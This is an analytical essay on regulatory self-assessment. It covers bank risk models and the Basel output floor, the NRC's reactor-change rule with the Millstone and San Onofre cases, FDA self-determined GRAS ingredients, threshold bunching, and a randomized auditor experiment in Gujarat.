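None of these studies shows a bank falsifying a number, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud. A bank can arrive at a low estimate in several innocent ways.

A bank with better data may correctly see that a company is safe when other banks do not. The German evidence partly supports this, because the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, but their estimated probabilities of default were still too low overall. A supervisor could in principle keep a bank's ranking of its borrowers and scale up the probabilities to match past defaults, which would preserve much of what the bank knows.

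Real differences between banks' assets explain most of the variation that the Basel Committee found. Differences in collateral can also explain why two banks expect different losses on the same company, but not why they disagree about how likely the company is to default, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all the company's loans.

Some national supervisors also set stricter minimums than others or require longer runs of data, which can make equally cautious banks look different. This complicates comparisons between countries but matters much less for the German study, where one country's supervisors oversaw both groups of loans.

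A winner's curse is the explanation that deserves the most attention. If five banks assess a company honestly and one happens to be too optimistic, that bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so supervisors see only its estimate. The effect is like that of a firm choosing the most favourable of several methods, except that the borrower makes the choice. It would also explain why new loans were the problem. Behn and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole gap, because the banks charged *higher* interest on the loans they reported as safer. It may well explain part of it, though, and supervisors would need a remedy that works even when no one has misbehaved.

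Prior approval was not enough, partly because supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, often with too few defaults to draw a firm conclusion. They also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans. The researchers had hindsight and could combine five years of data from all 45 banks.

### The investment banks that volunteered

American investment banks entered a similar arrangement by choice. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest ones use their own models, instead of fixed percentages, to calculate the capital of their brokerage subsidiaries. In return, the parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group. European law gave the firms a reason to agree, because foreign financial groups without a group-wide supervisor at home faced extra supervision in Europe. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan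 Stanley all joined. The firms therefore decided whether the group rules covered them and how to measure much of their risk.

By late September 2008 the programme had no independent investment banks left to supervise. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns in a rescue, Lehman was bankrupt, and Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, shut the programme down, saying "voluntary regulation does not work".

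According to SEC staff, the old rule limiting debt to 12 times capital had applied to the firms' brokerage subsidiaries and not to their parent companies, and the big brokers had long used a different test anyway. The staff were answering a popular account, which a former SEC official gave in the press in 2008, that the SEC had abolished the firms' debt limit and they had promptly borrowed more than 30 times their capital. The staff had the stronger case, and figures from Congress's audit office also show that several of the firms had been at least as indebted in 1998 as they were shortly before the crisis.

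The programme may still have been at fault. Shortly before it collapsed, Bear Stearns reported a capital ratio above 10%, although its assets were about 33 times its equity. If equity were its only capital, those figures would imply an average risk weight of about 30% on its assets. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had known about the firm's heavy concentration in mortgage securities but had not made the firm reduce it.

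How much the use of models contributed is still uncertain. Begley and colleagues note that the SEC used the same formula for market risk as bank regulators, and many banks under compulsory supervision needed rescuing too. Bear Stearns also failed because lenders stopped trusting it, and a capital ratio is a poor measure of how quickly that can happen. The fairest criticism of the programme is probably that supervisors accepted figures from the firms that they had reason to doubt.

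### What the Basel Committee closed in 2017

After the crisis, the Committee could have gone back to fixed weights. Instead it kept the models and limited what banks could gain from them. The reforms of December 2017 made four main changes:

- **Operational risk.** Banks lost the right to use their own models for losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, and had to use a standard formula instead.
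- **Large borrowers.** For big companies and other banks, a bank could still estimate the probability of default but no longer the loss given default.
- **Input floors.** The estimates themselves got minimum values. For a company, a bank must use a default probability of at least 0.05%.
- **The output floor.** A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard calculation would give.

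The input floor is very low. In the German data, the estimated probability of default for the safest-looking quarter of loans averaged 0.06%. That is above the floor, even though it was only about a ninth of the actual default rate.

The output floor has a larger effect. Suppose a bank's only assets are €1 billion of the example loans, and none of the borrowers has an external credit rating. The standard risk weight for such companies is normally 100%, so the floor is 72.5%.

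| Bank's estimate of $PD$ | Modelled risk weight | Risk weight after the floor | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 92% | €73.9 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | 72.5% | €58.0 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | 72.5% | €58.0 million |

The bank can still reduce its capital by about 21% if it halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, only slightly less than before. But once the estimate falls below about 0.55%, lowering it further saves nothing. (The example keeps Basel II's 45% for loss given default. The 2017 reforms cut the regulator's figure for most unsecured company loans to 40%, so the floor would take effect a little sooner.)

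In the German data, banks needed capital of 1.9% of the amount lent for the unsecured part of the loans with the lowest risk estimates, while actual defaults implied 6.1%. Under the floor, a bank holding only such loans would need 5.8%, which would close most of the gap.

Real banks hold a mixture of loans, and the floor applies to the total. Suppose half of a bank's loans have an honestly estimated 2% chance of default, which gives them a risk weight of 115%. If the bank estimated a 0.25% chance for the other half, their weight would be 49% and the average across all its loans would be 82%. The floor would not apply, however wrong the 0.25% estimate was.

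The floor also has a drawback. A bank whose borrowers have a 0.1% chance of default must hold as much capital as if the figure were 0.55%, so it has a reason to swap them for riskier borrowers who pay higher interest. This incentive was the main complaint about the 1988 rules. Basel II started with a temporary floor, which the Basel Committee set at 95% of the 1988 requirement and then lowered to 90% and 80%. In 2017 the Committee permanently accepted some of the old distortion in order to limit how far the models could reduce capital.

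### Late, and with exceptions

The Committee wanted countries to start applying the 2017 reforms in 2022 and to have the full output floor in place by 2027. During the pandemic it moved both dates back a year, and the largest jurisdictions have taken even longer.

The European Union's floor started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% for 2026, and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The EU also postponed the new rules on trading risk in 2024 and again in 2025, largely because it did not want its banks to face them before American banks did.

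One European exception weakens the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor can give an unrated company a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts the company's chance of default at 0.5% or less. In the example, a bank that estimates 0.5% would have a floor of 47%, which is 72.5% of 65%. Its modelled weight of 70% is well above that, so the floor has no effect. The bank's estimate therefore helps set the floor that is meant to limit how much the bank gains from that estimate. Only about 0.1% of companies in the German study had an external rating, so in Germany this exception could cover nearly every company that banks consider safe.

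The exception exists because many sound European companies have never paid for a credit rating, and a flat 100% risk weight would treat them all as average risks. But an outside check, or a test based on the company's published accounts, could have solved that problem without relying on the model that the floor is supposed to constrain.

Britain has finished its rules, which are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with the full floor following in 2030. It has delayed them several times, most recently in part to see what the United States would do.

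The United States already has a stricter limit in one respect. Its largest banks calculate their risk-weighted assets both by the standard method and with their own models, and must meet whichever requirement is tougher, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In 2023 regulators proposed to abolish banks' own models for credit risk. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the proposal would have kept a double calculation and extended it to more banks, with an output floor of 72.5% for the remaining internal models. It would also have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and the industry campaigned hard against it.

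In March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 plan with three linked proposals, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The new version drops the double calculation. The Federal Reserve approved the package six to one, as National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports, and a Fed official put the reduction in required capital at $20 billion to $21 billion across the banks. Michael Barr, who had led work on the 2023 plan, cast the only vote against and called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise". He thought the United States could adopt the Basel reforms without materially weakening its capital rules. On 1 December 2026 the Fed was still preparing the final version, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

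## Where self-screening has lasted: nuclear plant changes and food ingredients

Regulators have spent two decades limiting what banks can gain from their own risk models, but two older self-assessment clauses still leave the judgement to the company. American nuclear operators have judged for themselves since 1962 whether a change to a plant needs the regulator's approval. In the food industry, American companies have been able since 1958 to decide that an ingredient is safe enough to need no approval, without telling the regulator. These clauses may have lasted because they work or because nobody can see them failing.

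### Changing a reactor without asking

An American reactor's licence rests on a safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant and the accidents it should withstand. Operators change pumps, software and procedures all the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every change in advance. Its rule on such changes, 10 CFR 50.59, dates from 1962, according to NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). The process has three stages:

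1. An engineer screens the change, asking whether it could adversely affect a function that the safety report describes, the way staff control that function, or a calculation behind it. Swapping a valve for an identical one stops here.
2. If the change could have such an effect, the operator evaluates it against eight criteria.
3. If the change meets any of the eight, the operator must get a licence amendment before going ahead. The NRC reviews the change, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.

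The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence itself, as the text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) makes clear. Otherwise, it needs one only if the change would:

- make an accident that the report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
- make a failure of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
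- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
- make the consequences of such a failure more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident;
- create the possibility of an equipment failure with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the calculation method that the report used.

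The last criterion stops an operator from running several methods and reporting the lowest result. The NRC's 2026 proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that an operator can adjust its method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It can switch to a different method only if the NRC has already approved that one for the same purpose.

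Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 puts numbers on parts of what counts as "minimal". For example, a change may raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to a tenth of the gap between the present figure and the regulatory limit. If the present figure is 5 rem (a unit of dose) and the limit is 25, the first change may add 2 rem and the next, starting from 7, may add 1.8. Ten such changes in a row would raise the dose to about 18 rem without the NRC approving any of them. The rule therefore allows the safety margin to shrink somewhat, although the dose can never pass the limit this way and the guidance sets lower ceilings for some accidents.

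The operator must write down why each change that reaches the second stage needed no amendment. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The summaries leave out changes that stopped at screening, so mistakes at that stage are the hardest to find. But the NRC has resident inspectors at the plants, and its visiting teams sample screened-out changes as well as full evaluations.

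### The fuel pool at Millstone

In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, noticed that when the plant refuelled one of its three reactors, it routinely moved the whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool, although its safety analysis treated a third of the core as the normal amount. Galatis got little help from managers, and in 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by April all three reactors were out of service. One never ran again, and the others stayed shut for more than two years. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million.

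The failure at Millstone was mostly one of scope. Plant staff had drifted away from what the safety report described without treating the new practice as a change, so they wrote no evaluation for an inspector to read. This drift looks like erosion in the full sense. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the practice and not acted.

Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the commissioners that practice across the industry also differed from what NRC staff expected in several areas. The wording of the old rule was partly to blame. It required approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which arose if the chance or consequences of an accident "may be increased", or if a change reduced a "margin of safety". Read literally, "may be increased" covered an increase of any size. Operators had sensibly assumed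 that negligible increases did not count, but they differed on what was negligible.

The NRC replaced this wording in 1999 with the eight criteria. They are more definite than the old test, but "more than a minimal increase" is also a higher threshold than any increase. In *Changes, Tests and Experiments*, part of its inspection manual, the NRC acknowledges that the revision gave operators some limited extra flexibility. The revision therefore narrowed the operators' judgement but also loosened the requirement, so it is hard to classify as closure.

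### San Onofre's new steam generators

Steam generators are tall vessels in which hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Southern California Edison replaced all four at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. The new ones had more tubes, a different alloy and different internal supports. Edison got amendments for some technical specifications, but judged under 50.59 that the new design itself needed no prior approval.

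A tube leaked in January 2012, less than a year after the second reactor restarted. Tubes had been rubbing against one another, and eight later failed pressure tests. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had used a computer model that badly underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013.

NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 without objecting. In 2014 the agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had missed opportunities to question it, and could not be sure that Edison had been right to proceed without an amendment. A full review might not have caught the fault either, because reviewers could easily have accepted the same model. The fault could have been missed without anyone being dishonest, because the evaluation could be no more reliable than the vibration analysis it used.

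In a report on the failure, Mitsubishi wrote that its designers had considered changes to reduce the risk of wear. One difficulty, it wrote, was that the changes might make the design harder to justify under 50.59. Edison replied that it would never have installed equipment it believed to be unsafe. Even so, the prospect of a long review seems to have discouraged a modification that might have helped, much as the permit rules can discourage the owner of an old coal plant from upgrading it.

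### What the NRC proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The resulting July 2026 proposal would change 50.59 in two ways, and its comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

The first change applies to the two criteria on the likelihood of accidents and equipment failures. An operator could show that an increase was minimal with a probabilistic model of the whole plant, which estimates how often the core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radiation would escape early. The NRC would need to have accepted the model for an earlier application, and the operator would have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. This could well make determinations more consistent than engineering judgement does. It would also make them depend on the operator's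 own risk estimate, and a supervisor can approve a model whose estimates turn out too low, as happened with German banks.

The second change would relax the eighth criterion. An operator with an NRC-approved programme for testing its models could adopt a new method without asking the NRC first. The NRC would review how the operator decides that a model is credible, instead of reviewing each model. The NRC argues that some plants still rely on decades-old methods because getting approval for a better one is slow and expensive. The complaint is fair, and a serious testing programme might have exposed the flaws in the San Onofre model. But in 1999 the NRC wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" when a new method gave less cautious results. The proposal would replace that limit with trust in the operator's testing process, so a lot would depend on how often inspectors checked that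 process.

### Safe because the company says so

Food companies have had much more freedom to screen themselves. In 1958, Congress required them to get approval for new additives, but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or GRAS. Congress was thinking of common ingredients such as oil and vinegar, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company decide for itself whether a substance qualifies.

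On paper, an ingredient exempted as GRAS must meet the same safety test as an additive, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", and the evidence must also be public and widely accepted. The procedure is different, because a company can either notify the FDA and ask for its opinion or start selling without doing so. *Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, points out that the company can go ahead even if the FDA finds the evidence insufficient. The FDA could then take enforcement action.

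By March 2025 the FDA had closed 1,215 notices, according to its economic analysis *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*. It had no questions about 79% of them and found the evidence insufficient for 2%. Companies withdrew the other 19%, but withdrawing a notice doesn't stop a company from selling the ingredient.

### Who judged 451 ingredients

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, looked at who had made the safety judgement in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012:

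| Who judged the ingredient safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0% |

Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people, and one person sat on 128. A panellist who wants more work has a reason to agree with the client. But Neltner and colleagues say they did not show that any decision was biased, and they accept that experienced panellists may know the criteria well.

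The FDA published draft advice on panels in 2017, including on conflicts of interest, but it seems to have had little effect. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that none of the panels after the draft's publication followed its advice. Seven people held 46% of the seats, whereas the ten busiest people in the 2013 study had held 43%. Two of the three researchers had also worked on that study, and Neltner worked for a campaign group, but anyone can check the counts against the public files they came from.

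### The ingredients nobody reported

These figures cover only companies that chose to notify the FDA. Only estimates exist for the rest. A 2011 study, also led by Neltner, estimated that there were about 1,000 undisclosed GRAS substances. The FDA treats that as a lower bound and assumes there are 1,000 to 3,000, with about 1,000 companies involved.

Nobody knows whether these ingredients are riskier than the ones in the notices. They might be, since a company with weak evidence has more reason not to submit a notice. But one international food company told GAO that it made about five undisclosed determinations a year, usually for new uses of substances already considered safe.

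GAO found that the FDA had announced in 1997 that it would randomly audit companies' evidence, but had never done so. The agency could not have audited the undisclosed determinations because it did not know which companies had made them. FDA officials said this was not a concern, since the law makes companies responsible. GAO recommended audits "or some other means" of monitoring, and later closed the recommendation when the FDA issued guidance encouraging companies to document their reasoning.

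Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the FDA asked for a determination it had not received. In 2010, after reports of deaths and serious injuries, the agency wrote to four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks, none of which had made a determination.

A later case began in much the same way in 2022, when several hundred people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil product. Its maker blamed an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA did not confirm the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS.

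### The case for leaving it alone

Defenders of the practice say most GRAS substances are low-risk, and FDA officials told GAO much the same. Food manufacturers often prefer ingredients that the FDA has looked at, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to notify the agency. This incentive is weaker when a company makes an ingredient for its own products, or sells to customers who don't ask whether the FDA has looked at it.

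NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a critic of the 2013 study who said, of the busy panellists, that the researchers "should be pleased" that such a distinguished toxicologist had taken part. He has a point about competence, but it doesn't address who pays the toxicologist.

The flavour industry's record is a better defence of self-screening. Its trade association runs a standing panel of eight academics, who declare their finances and don't know which company submitted a substance. The association reports every decision to the FDA. The FDA now prohibits 20 of the 3,016 flavourings the panel has evaluated. This is somewhat reassuring, but the FDA doesn't routinely review the panel's decisions and may have missed some bad ones.

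### A rule that would require companies to tell the FDA

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-determination of GRAS status, NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) reports. The milder proposal that followed in August 2026 would require companies to notify the FDA of most GRAS conclusions, but they would still reach those conclusions themselves. They could start selling an ingredient before sending the notice, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*.

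The law firm also expects a serious legal challenge. In 2010, FDA officials told GAO that they would need new authority from Congress to require notices, and opponents will no doubt cite this in court. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year. It could not quantify the benefits, partly because it has no data on how much illness undisclosed ingredients cause. Comments are due by 9 December 2026. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*, if the FDA adopts the rule as proposed, companies will have to comply about 20 months after it publishes the final version.

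### A supervised clause and an undisclosed one

The two regimes differ in every part of the clause:

| | Nuclear plant changes | Food ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Eight, measured against the plant's own safety report | Reasonable certainty of no harm, with general agreement among experts |
| Record | Compulsory written evaluation | The FDA encourages one |
| Disclosure | Summary at least every two years, without screened-out changes | Voluntary |
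| Inspection | Resident inspectors and sampled files | No random audits by 2010 |
| Power to overrule | The NRC can demand an amendment, impose fines or keep a plant shut | The FDA can act against an ingredient once it knows about it |

The two industries differ in too many ways to credit inspection for the better nuclear record. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, and each owner has a licence and an asset worth billions to lose, while the FDA deals with thousands of food companies. A leaking steam generator sets off an alarm, but an ingredient that slightly raises the rate of some disease over twenty years may never be noticed. Neither case has a comparison group, so nobody can say how many accidents or illnesses prior approval would have prevented.

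The comparison is more useful for judging what each clause's survival shows. The nuclear clause failed publicly at least twice, and each time investigators could check the operator's actions against a safety report and, at San Onofre, a written evaluation as well. After Millstone, the NRC used what it learned to rewrite the rule. The food clause has produced fewer such scandals, but nobody could have counted its failures. GAO identified the gap in 2010 and the clause continued unchanged for another sixteen years, so its survival is almost no evidence that it works.

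The FDA's proposal would mainly change what the table lists under disclosure, and the agency may struggle with the resulting workload. It has received about 48 notices a year since 1998. At that rate, 2,000 undisclosed ingredients would be about 40 years of work. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, the proposal therefore offers a shorter form for ingredients already on sale, which would not require safety data at the outset. The FDA would learn which of these ingredients companies are putting in food, but would have to ask for evidence that they are safe.

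## What replaces self-judgement, and how well the replacements work

Compulsory notice, which the FDA has proposed for food ingredients, is one of the milder ways to confine a self-assessment clause. Six devices are common, and most real reforms combine several of them:

| Device | What it changes in the clause | What it costs | How firms get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line criterion | Replaces the firm's own standard with a figure | Covers some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones | Staying just under the line, or splitting a site in two |
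| Floor | Limits how far the firm's estimate can lower the requirement | Careful firms gain less from accurate estimates | Taking more risk wherever the floor sets the requirement anyway |
| Coverage by default, with exemption on application | Gives the decision to the regulator | Staff time, and delay for firms with a good case | Sending in more applications than anyone can read |
| Compulsory notice of each determination | Makes the record visible | Paperwork, and somebody has to read it | Vague notices, or no notice at all |
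| Third-party assessor | Adds someone who can contradict the firm | Fees, and enough qualified people | Shopping for a lenient assessor |
| Penalty for false declarations | Makes it more expensive to be overruled | Investigations and lawsuits | Avoiding any study that would reveal the truth |

These devices differ importantly in what happens when a firm does nothing. Under an ordinary self-assessment clause, a firm that never considers the question stays outside the rule and nobody finds out. Compulsory notice is of limited help, because a firm that ignores the safeguard can ignore the notice requirement too. Under coverage by default, a firm must install the safeguard unless it asks for an exemption and gives its reasons. This is the natural remedy where firms decide whether a rule covers them, but it is hard to staff, which is partly why FERC dropped the idea of approving exceptions to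 the grid rules in advance.

A floor needs far fewer staff because the regulator can apply it without examining a firm's estimate, as with the output floor for banks. Penalties need the fewest staff in advance but the most afterwards, because someone has to prove what the firm knew.

### Staying just under the line

A fixed threshold is easy for inspectors to apply, but firms also know where it is. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it has the potential to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 25 tons in places with extremely dirty air and 10 tons in the Los Angeles area. A major source faces tighter standards and has to renew its permits more often.

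Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permit data for 46,348 facilities in nine states and found that plants cluster just below the lines, which economists call bunching. In their model, crossing the 100-ton line by a little isn't worthwhile, and the smallest plant that chooses to be a major source has potential emissions of about 124 tons. Plants above the line face stricter standards and also heavier enforcement, by about half a standard deviation on an index of inspections, violations and penalties.

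Some of this bunching may reduce pollution at plants the rule doesn't formally cover, as when an owner installs cleaner equipment to get from 110 tons to 99. But a plant's potential emissions are calculated from its design and permit limits, and plants near the line actually emitted only about a fifth of their potential. An owner may therefore be able to get under the line by giving up hours of operation that the plant never used. The results are preliminary, and Ozaltun and colleagues have not yet estimated how pollution would change if the line moved or disappeared.

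Livestock farms behave similarly. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011) found that US operations avoided the rules for large farms mainly by entering the industry at sizes just below the threshold. This makes sense, because planning a smaller barn is cheaper than emptying part of a big one. In California's carbon market, 40% of firms are small enough to be exempt, and Oumarou's *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) found that firms clustered near the threshold after the rules began.

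Firms do not always bunch below a threshold, though. Some US securities rules become stricter once a company's "public float", the value of the shares that outsiders hold, reaches $75 million. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found no detectable bunching below that line before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. Researchers sometimes use the size of the cluster to estimate what a rule costs, because firms would have no reason to avoid a rule that cost them nothing, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains. But the size of the cluster also depends on how easily firms can change their own size. A farmer can stay under a limit on herd size by buying fewer cows, but few companies want to reduce their public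 float by lowering their share price.

Bunching at least alerts the regulator, because a spike at 99 tons is easy to spot on a chart. A clause requiring what is "reasonable" produces no such spike, because it has no threshold for firms to stay just below.

### Who pays the auditor

A spike just below a limit can also mean somebody invented the numbers. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried to make up for weak government inspections by requiring yearly outside audits of the plants with the most potential to pollute. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the state pollution board.

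The scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

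Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random for a new system:

- The researchers picked the plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
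- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants.

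Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' repeat readings. The auditors seem to have picked figures that looked compliant without looking too good, because if plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered in the same range.

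The new system removed most of the false reporting. Across all pollutants, the regression results imply roughly these figures:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Share of violations missing from the auditor's report | 65% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The difference therefore came mostly from the terms of the job, not from the auditors' honesty. Higher pay alone does not explain the difference well either. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old price. An auditor who expected no checks would have made more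 money by taking the higher fee and not doing the work properly.

Duflo and colleagues could not test the four parts separately, but reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. The change in pay therefore probably helped.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

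The board's enforcement habits explain how both can be true. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases over ten times the limit. A plant at twelve times the limit therefore had a strong reason to get down to four times the limit, but little reason to go further. Better information made the plants respond to the penalties the board imposed, which differed somewhat from those in the law.

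The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting. The reduction came from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have started colluding with the people who checked them. The researchers put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

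The new system did not address which plants the audit requirement covered. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the requirement didn't apply to them, and random assignment made no clear difference to that share. The dirtiest plants appeared especially likely not to file.

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. Contractors would have done the same under the Pentagon's suspended certification programme. India has since moved towards the design tested in the Gujarat experiment. National rules issued in August 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. By June 2026 the environment minister was presenting compulsory audits as a way to fight illegal mining, *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports.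 Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, but without the repeated readings a plant can still secretly pay its assigned auditor.

### Promises that nobody enforces

An industry worried about new regulation may offer to police itself. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments consider inherently unsafe or untrustworthy. American chemical companies were in this position in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

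In 1989 the industry's main trade association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its members, who later numbered about 180. The programme listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The chief executive signed the self-assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the company had to verify the self-assessment, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

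King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic releases that plants report to the federal government. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the sample covered 1,500 companies (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The study weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. Members were dirtier than comparable firms, and between 1990 and 1996 they improved no faster.

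Some models showed members improving more slowly, but this finding is fragile. It disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, though that test was weak because few firms joined or left the programme. Members may also have measured their releases more carefully, which would make them look worse. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period studied, so a member could truthfully report good progress every year while doing no better than firms outside the programme.

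King and Lenox mention a nuclear industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that does the same job with stronger enforcement. It had twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Some firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had made this promise were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record.

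This is a problem for regulators, because the firms they most want to reform are the least likely to keep their word. The findings about threats and surveillance can be reconciled, because a company can promise almost anything to make a particular threat go away, whereas regular inspections continue after the promise. Since the facilities chose whether to commit, the study can't prove that extra inspections would have made any of them more sincere. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

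### What gets a clause closed

Comparable data are probably the best reason to close a clause. On the grid and in German banking, many firms had answered the same question, so outsiders could see that the answers were implausible as a group without proving that any one firm had lied. This is a good argument for making firms file notices even when the regulator is too busy to read every one. A hundred notices in the same format may show that one consultant approves everything, which nobody could learn from a single file.

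Disasters get attention much faster, but the response often leaves the judgement with the regulated party. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry wrote its own code. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put company auditors under a new oversight body, but Congress did not require companies to change their auditors regularly, even though three former chairmen of the SEC had testified in favour of it.

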